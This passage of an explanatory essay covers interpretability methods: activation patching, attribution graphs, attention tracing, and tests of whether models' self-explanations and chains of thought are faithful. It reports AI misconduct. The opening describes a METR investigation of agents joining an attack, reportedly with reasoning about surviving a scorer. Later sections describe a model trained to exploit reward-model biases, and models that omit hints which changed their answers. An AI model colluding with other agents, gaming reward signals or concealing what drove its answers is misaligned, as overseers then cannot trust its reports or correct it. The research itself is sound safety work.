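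This is better evidence than a single sentence about survival in a chain of thought, because the reasoning, messages and actions all fit the same account. But they also fit other accounts. Agents received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have taken as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that their training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. METR itself mentions a general inclination to help other agents. A particular agent might have joined because another agent asked it to, and written about the scorer only to justify joining.

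One could test this by cutting an agent's transcript shortly before it joined, correcting its belief about the scorer, and rerunning it from there many times. If it joined just as often, that belief would be a poor explanation of why it took part. METR couldn't do this for the internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had led to the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR would include both questions in a full investigation, which could take weeks or months.

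METR calls its answers preliminary and says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. The agents also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which is a particular problem for explaining motives because they could report its stated reason as the real one.

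## Which computations inside the model produced the response?

A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its response. An investigator who has the weights can study that computation by recording and changing activations during a forward pass.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Suppose the library's chatbot answers without writing out its reasoning. An investigator gives it two prompts that differ only in the month, and it answers "5 p.m." for Friday 5 June and "6 p.m." for Friday 5 March. She records the activations from the June run, then runs the March prompt again and replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the one from June. Researchers call this activation patching. If the output moves towards "5", the June activation carried information about the month, and later layers could use it.

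She can measure the movement with the network's token scores. Let $d$ be the score of "5" minus the score of "6". If $d$ is 2 in the June run, −2 in the March run and 1 after the patch, then

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{March}}}{d_{\text{June}} - d_{\text{March}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{2-(-2)} = 0.75$$

The patch moved the scores three quarters of the way from March to June. She can repeat this at every layer and position to map where the network held information about the month. The fractions from different patches needn't add up to 1, because one activation may affect another.

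She can also copy in the other direction. Copying a June activation into the March run tests whether that activation is enough to produce "5" there, while copying a March activation into the June run tests whether "5" depended on the June activation it replaces. If two attention heads both carry the month, overwriting only one of them in the June run may change nothing, just as deleting one of the museum's two documents changed nothing.

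Patching also lets an investigator run Halpern's test on the museum's chatbot. The test requires removing the leaflet while holding the model's memory at "does not recall". An investigator who knows which activations would carry the recalled hour can record them in the original run and hold them at those values in the run without the leaflet.

Finding those activations is difficult. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that patching takes a lot of computation because each step needs its own forward pass, and that faster methods only approximate the effects. A successful patch also shows only where some information was, not how the network represented or used it. An activation vector can contain thousands of numbers, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The results also depend on the comparison prompt. Comparing June with March reveals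 little about how the model processed the notice, because both prompts contain the same notice.

### A replacement that is easier to read

Ameisen's team at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to describe the steps between a prompt and one token of the output. They begin by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It receives the same input as an MLP and tries to produce the same output, but it uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

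$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where the matrix $W_{enc}^\ell$ determines what each feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. In the team's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

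Here $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. Training penalises its difference from the real output. It also penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero.

The team trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. Training transcoders takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the team estimates that it would take roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU.

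Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Still, an investigator can't use a replacement model to explain a response if the replacement might have produced a different one.

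The team therefore adapts the replacement model to a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each head takes from each earlier token) and its normalisation denominators (the numbers the network divides its activations by to keep them at a manageable scale). They then freeze both at the recorded values. They also calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation of it, and add that difference back as a fixed quantity called an error node. The resulting local replacement model exactly reproduces the original's activations and output on this prompt.

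The error nodes guarantee this exact match, so it is no evidence that the transcoder has found the right mechanism. A transcoder that had learned nothing would also match, because its error nodes would contain the entire output of every MLP. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. The match covers only what happened on this prompt, but a causal account also has to predict what would happen if something inside the network changed.

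### Building the graph

A graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. Each edge measures the direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$. For a feature, this is its activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight is the sum over all direct routes from the source to the target, including those through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight into a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 3. The contributions can be added this way because the transcoder has replaced the MLPs and the team has frozen the other nonlinear parts.

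Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ is now the table of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A^2$ covers the two-step paths, $A^3$ the three-step paths and so on, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The team keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a more generous setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph, as opposed to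 error nodes and pruned features.

Finally, people label the features by reading texts that activate them and seeing which tokens the features promote. They group features that play similar roles into supernodes. Labels are easy to get wrong. In two-digit addition, where the researchers could check each feature against every possible sum, they found they had made numerous mistakes when labeling from text examples alone. For example, they had labeled a feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

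### An invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model had to assemble the acronym from the words.

The graph has a path to the output from each of the last three words. "Digital" activates features that promote a D in the first remaining place, "Analytics" activates features that promote an A in the middle, and "Group" activates features that promote a G at the end. These feed into features for "DA" and "DAG", which promote the output. Other features represent a position inside an acronym that already has its N. Three separate features respond to "digital" with different capitalization and in different contexts, but the team groups them into one supernode because only the initial D matters here.

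The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although a reader would expect the N to help the model find its place. The team suspects that the word mainly affected where the model attended, which the graph leaves out because it holds attention patterns fixed.

To test the graph, the researchers set the features in one supernode at a time to the negative of their original values in the original model. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the "DA" features. Suppressing the "A in the middle" supernode at the same strength had only a minor effect on the output, but suppressing it at five times the strength had a clear effect. The researchers explain the minor effect partly by the supernode's size, since it has one feature and the supernode for D has six.

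### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The idea of replacing Texas features with California features, described in the first section, came from an attribution graph. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital, and these two sets of features together make "Austin" more likely.

Lindsey and colleagues tested each part separately. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. This is good evidence for two separable routes, because each intervention changed the part of the answer that the graph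 linked to the suppressed features.

The graph also contains a shortcut, a direct positive connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model may have learned to associate the two cities without going through Texas. In the swap experiment, the California features outweighed this shortcut and changed the answer. The shortcut might have been enough to produce "Austin" if the Texas features had been turned off and not replaced. The swap therefore shows that the model used the intermediate step, but not that the step was necessary.

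Parallel routes like this are common. In Haiku's graph for "36+59", one route finds the last digit and another finds the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen's team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that only the last digit would change, but it didn't reliably predict the new digit.

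### How far to trust a graph

Some of these confirmations are weaker than they look. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the output. If the investigator keeps attention frozen and suppresses A, B will fall almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same direct connection she used to calculate the edge from A to B. She learns more from whether C and the output also change. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

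The team's interventions are also strong. A transcoder feature can't naturally go below zero, but the researchers often have to push it there before the output changes. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting a feature to zero leaves the rest working. They typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. An investigator who can choose the strength and the layers needs a control to show that an unrelated feature wouldn't have had the same effect.

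Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, measured the change in later features, and compared it with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match in order. This is fairly good evidence that strong connections in a graph correspond to strong effects in the model. But the comparison didn't include whether each effect was positive or negative, and a rank correlation doesn't show that the graph gives the right effect sizes.

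The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew with each layer, and the effects differed even more in size than in direction. A graph is therefore more reliable over a few steps than over a long chain, and a claim that an early feature caused the output needs its own experiment.

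The choice of transcoder can also change the account. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer has a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder compresses this path into features at the first layer. The longer graph also contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another, which the shorter one omits. If that reinforcement happens in the model, the shorter graph is easier to read but shows the wrong mechanism, and comparing outputs could not reveal the error.

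Error nodes also limit the account, because they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. In one graph, for a sentence ending "available via telephone", about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. In a harder case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't find what had triggered the refusal.

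Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be the cause. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invented an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were off, which an ordinary graph doesn't show. The team found these features by comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about the made-up Michael Batkin. The problem of the foil applies here too, because explaining why the model answered rather than declined requires a comparison with a case in which it declined.

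These problems help explain why the team got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they are a poor guide to how often the method would work on a response someone else chose.

### Why did attention go there?

Freezing the attention patterns leaves the largest gap in these graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B. According to the graph, it did so because attention carried the token "B" from the question to the end of the prompt. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the model picked B rather than A or C, because the model made that choice by attending to one option and not the others.

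Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A head decides how much the current position should take from an earlier one by combining the vectors at the two positions into a score. If $x_q$ is the vector at the current position (the query side) and $x_k$ the vector at the earlier position (the key side), the score is

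$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Each vector is roughly a sum of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus terms for a constant bias and for errors. The investigator can list the pairs that raised the score the most. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so she knows which heads to examine.

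In the multiple-choice case, a fairly small group of heads carried the edge from option B. These heads generally attend to anything marked by "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the experiments supported the mechanism.

This explains why the model chose B, but not what made the "correct answer" features active on 1945. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the war's end in the question seem to activate them, but error nodes hide the details. So we know how the model used its judgement that 1945 was right, but much less about how it reached that judgement.

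The researchers also used the extension to study how Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits it, and others do so when it doesn't. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed to no. They didn't find clear evidence of the more obvious method, which would be to recall the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow".

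The network also has backups of the kind that make deletion tests fail. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". To stop it, the team had to intervene on many attention heads, roughly 3% to 10% of them. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts doing so. When they froze the attention of all the other heads at their original values, as Halpern's definition allows, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

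The method still explains each score separately, even though a head divides its attention among all positions. A head may attend to position B partly because something lowered the scores of A and C. Those scores are available, but someone has to check them by hand for such effects. The extension also replaces the transcoders with a different set of features, so the effects that pass through the MLPs can no longer simply be added together.

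### Tracing one prompt at a time

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace attention without training a replacement at all. Their method, ACC++, needs only one forward pass on the prompt. It splits a head's matrix into simple parts using singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

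Each part pairs a direction $u_k$ at the current position with a direction $v_k$ at the earlier one, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. The method then works backwards:

1. Choose a head and the two token positions that its attention connected.
2. Split the vector at each position into the contributions of earlier heads, MLPs and the token itself.
3. Split each contribution again along the head's directions. Each piece is a candidate signal.
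4. Estimate how much each signal raised the attention between the two positions, and remove the largest ones until the attention falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

Step 4 is a but-for test on a set of signals, but it measures their effect on a head's attention rather than on the model's response. A head could attend to a token without affecting the answer. Franco and colleagues therefore start from components that directly affect the answer, and report that ablating subsets of the signals often measurably affected the model's performance. ACC++ also treats each MLP as a single component, so it leaves out the computations inside it that transcoders are meant to reveal.

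Franco and colleagues applied the method to a standard test called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". They found clusters of different circuits for this task in each model, whereas researchers have often looked for a single circuit. Which circuit GPT-2 used depended heavily on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small model, it depended heavily on minor details of wording. The same attention heads often appeared in several clusters but received different signals. In a version of the test with four languages, the models reused components across languages, but many signals were specific to one language.

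A circuit that researchers find by averaging over many prompts may therefore combine mechanisms that never operate together in any single response.

The traces are compact, averaging 87 nodes and 215 connections for this task in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. But they can still be hard to understand. In a test of interpretability, one language model wrote a short description of each signal, and another judged whether the description fitted texts that strongly activated the signal better than it fitted random texts. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three.

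### From one token to a whole response

An attribution graph explains one token, and a response may have hundreds, so the investigator has to choose the token that matters, such as the "5" in "5 p.m." The cause of that token may come much earlier in the text. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active on the line break before the second line began. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Intervening at the other positions they tried did not change the ending. A reader could not detect this plan from the text. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied.

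In another of their cases, the response depended on both an internal cause and chance. Other researchers had trained a model to cater to the known biases of reward models, the programs that score responses during training. When asked to list top law schools, the model added a reminder to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. From the point where the list ended, 42% of 50 sampled continuations mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote, which another of the biases favors. Suppressing features that represent these biases reduced the figures to 6% and 0%. The bias features therefore explain why the model added irrelevant advice, but not why it mentioned 9-1-1 rather than voting. Both were likely in that context, and which one appeared depended on random sampling.

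The same model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. In the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and other features related to recipes contributed more. Yet steering the bias features negatively changed the answer to "vegetables". A small contribution can decide between two nearly tied answers, so the strongest path in a graph doesn't always best explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

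Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that reading the graphs takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features and gets useful results, but only on one model and 15 reference graphs. Its grouping ignores each feature's layer, position and connections to other features, which a person would use to follow a path.

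Text length also limits tracing in practice. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traces the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B-IT, keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. The museum's leaflet, at several hundred tokens, would be too long. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) handles long reasoning by tracing only selected tokens and building a compact graph for each sentence, so the result depends on which tokens are selected.

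One can also narrow the question to how two models differ. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, and its graphs include only the difference between the two. The graphs therefore help to explain why the reasoning model wrote "Wait" where the base model might have carried on. Two classes of feature appear to be broadly responsible for the "Wait". Earlier signs of backtracking in the text also promote another "Wait", apparently through the base model's ordinary tendency to repeat patterns.

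*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images, although human experts still work out the final circuit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, lists the graphs among the practical tools that the company used to investigate the model's behaviour before release. This is evidence that the method can be useful on a frontier model, but the accuracy figures above may not apply there. The 50% agreement came from an 18-layer research model, and a larger model would need its own transcoder and tests.

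## Can the model say why it gave its response?

Tracing a network's internals requires the weights and hours of work, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Suppose the library's visitor asks why after reading "5 p.m.", and the chatbot replies, "I checked your date against the summer timetable." The model generates this self-explanation the same way it generates any other text. Her question is added to the context, and the network runs again for each token of the reply.

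By then, the forward pass that produced the "5" is over. Attention can still take information from the vectors at earlier positions, including the one from which the model predicted the "5", so the model can use some results of the earlier computation. But it doesn't have to, because the notice, the date and the answer are all in the context, and someone who knew nothing about the network could write the same sentence from them.

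### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's account of why it gave a response is not an explanation. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the original output, and the model can't do this if it can't access that information while it writes. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but it doesn't give the model access to the mechanism. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is meant to describe.

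Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. This shows how easily people trust a model's statements about its own output, although the lawyers asked whether the cases existed, not why ChatGPT had produced them. Sarkar proposes that chatbots answer requests for explanations with a disclaimer, followed by arguments for and against the original answer.

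His argument depends on the "if". A report can come from a separate process and still be correct. A car's fuel gauge is separate from its tank, but it gives the right reading because a sensor connects them. Similarly, the relevant information has to reach the report, and different facts would have to produce a different report. A model's attention can reach its earlier activations, but only experiments can show whether the model uses them when it explains itself.

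Sarkar's standard is also too strict for many questions. He notes that people rarely mention neurology when they explain what they did. The explanation "because of the summer sentence" doesn't mention activations either, but it gives a cause that an investigator can check by deleting the sentence. Sarkar is right, though, that a model's account of itself deserves no extra trust just because it is in the first person.

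### How Haiku says it adds

In the earlier example of 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph had one route for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. If so, the model would probably describe the school method whatever happened inside the network. This conclusion depends on the graph being right. The description is also partly right, since the 6 and the 9 determine the last digit in both methods. But an engineer who relied on it would look for a carrying step that the graph doesn't contain.

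### Planting a hint

Few researchers can trace a computation in this way, so most tests of self-explanations plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, usually wrong, answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of its explanations in those cases mention the hint.

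*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. These tests usually examine the chain of thought rather than a reply to a later "why?", but either way the question is whether the model's own words reveal what influenced it.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the design to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more open. Ordinary chat models seem to do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models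 from three companies mentioned the cues more often than chat models did, and that even the best of the seven chat models generally performed poorly.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. The two methods disagreed about which models were the most open:

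| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the first method and first by the second. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods use different definitions of acknowledging a hint. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor who supposedly favoured an answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. For these hints, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% by keyword search and 53.9% by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement. A chain of thought can mention the professor but present the answer as independently derived, even when it matches the professor's.

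DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate of 74.8% is nearly twice what Anthropic reported. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the gap isn't evidence that models have become more open.

Chance can also affect the rates. Young compared one run with the hint and one without, at temperature 0, which doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. Suppose merely rerunning a question changed the answer 6% of the time, with the new answers spread evenly over the other three options. Then 2% of questions would switch to the hinted answer by chance, and the hint would seem to have had an influence when it hadn't. This matters most for the hint that the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation, which had the lowest acknowledgement rate, at 35.5%. Models switched to the answer given in this hint in only about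 11% of runs, so nearly a fifth of those switches would be accidental, and in those cases the models would be correct not to mention the hint.

Users often see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has little room for an explanation. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

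*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted hints in models' reasoning. The hints sharply reduced how often the models gave answers that they otherwise gave more than 99% of the time. The models' explanations disclosed plausible hints only some of the time and extreme hints almost never. Even Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible hints substantially more often, disclosed only 17.9% of the extreme ones.

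### Does silence make an explanation unfaithful?

Even a faithful account leaves out a great deal. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests wrongly classify such incomplete accounts as unfaithful.

Researchers ran the usual test on three small models, checking whether the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. At least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. In one of their other tests on those chains, the researchers replaced each chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in one, so the written reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

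They also had the models answer each question 128 times, to see whether the hint would turn up in some of the explanations. If $n$ of the samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 samples, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an option, extra samples hardly helped.

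Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for professor hints as a sign of incompleteness. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. A user normally sees only one response, and mentions of the hint in the other 15 don't make hers more informative.

Their strongest point is that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava used a method that separates these routes and found that unmentioned hints acted partly through the chain. The same seems to have happened when Macar and colleagues' hint slightly influenced many sentences. In such cases the chain is part of the cause of the answer, so it is wrong to call it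 a mere rationalisation.

Whether the omission matters depends on the question. Suppose a user wants to know why the model chose B rather than the answer it would have given without the hint. The hint made the difference, so an explanation that leaves it out doesn't answer her question, even if every sentence in it is true.

Chains of thought may be more reliable when a problem is too hard to solve without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that observed that reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and in those cases the later text can't have produced that answer.

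### Naming the document that mattered

A more direct test is to ask the model which part of its context influenced it most. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, with documents on both sides. For 200 questions, the model was asked to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most. Naphade then removed the documents one at a time and measured the change in the probability of "yes". The model named the right document for 26% of the questions.

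With about nine documents per question, random guessing would be right roughly 11% of the time. So the model did better than chance, but a user who relied on its choice would usually be misled.

The test may make the model look worse than it is. Removing one document at a time misses the influence of documents that repeat one another. Also, by Naphade's main measure, supplying all the documents changed this model's probability of "yes" by only about 0.7 percentage points on average, although another passage in the paper gives an average rise of 7.4 points. If the smaller figure is right, the most influential document may often have had only slightly more influence than the next, in which case choosing the wrong one would matter little.

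### Do self-explanations help people predict the model?

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models are less likely to follow a misleading hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Another model then predicted the first model's answer for a real case that differed in at most two details. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

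$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained information about how they made these judgements.

But a sensible explanation from any source might help with such predictions, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, so the other model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

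The remaining tenth suggests that models have some information about themselves that others lack. Part of this advantage may come from reasoning that only the model can access, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage. This doesn't show that a model's explanation draws on what happened during a particular response. The model may only have better information about its general tendencies, much as someone who usually orders fish can guess why she ordered it last Tuesday without remembering the meal.

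The averages also don't show how badly some explanations failed. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. They ran each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

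### Training models to explain themselves

Some researchers have trained models to give better explanations, using the results of experiments as the correct answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer, and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results. On new questions, the copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the model without this training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same results, was right about Qwen only 58.1% of the time.

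The advantage was smaller when the models had to predict the effects of activation patching. The trained Qwen was right about itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 54.1% of the time. So after training, a model can explain itself better than a different model can, but a closely related model may do just as well. When the task was to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did no better. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations.

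Training also changes the model, so its explanations might describe its old behaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the original model, which makes it self-explanation only in a loose sense. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing how it answered ordinary questions. Its answers still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals, even though the explanations it was trained on described only its old behaviour.

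They then used activation patching to test whether the answer and the explanation depended on the same activations. They measured how far each patch shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the two effects. Some correlation is inevitable, since replacing information about the question can affect anything the model writes about it. In a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not follow its new behaviour, the correlation was 0.527. This difference is good evidence that the training connected the explanation to the computation behind the answer.

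Sarkar assumes that this kind of connection is missing. But it came from special training, and the explanations covered only how the answer would change without a given cue. An ordinary chatbot may have no such connection when asked why it gave an answer.

A model may also detect an influence without mentioning it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words or users' opinions into questions. In their hypothetical example, a model answers "to be helpful" when asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" into the question changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word.

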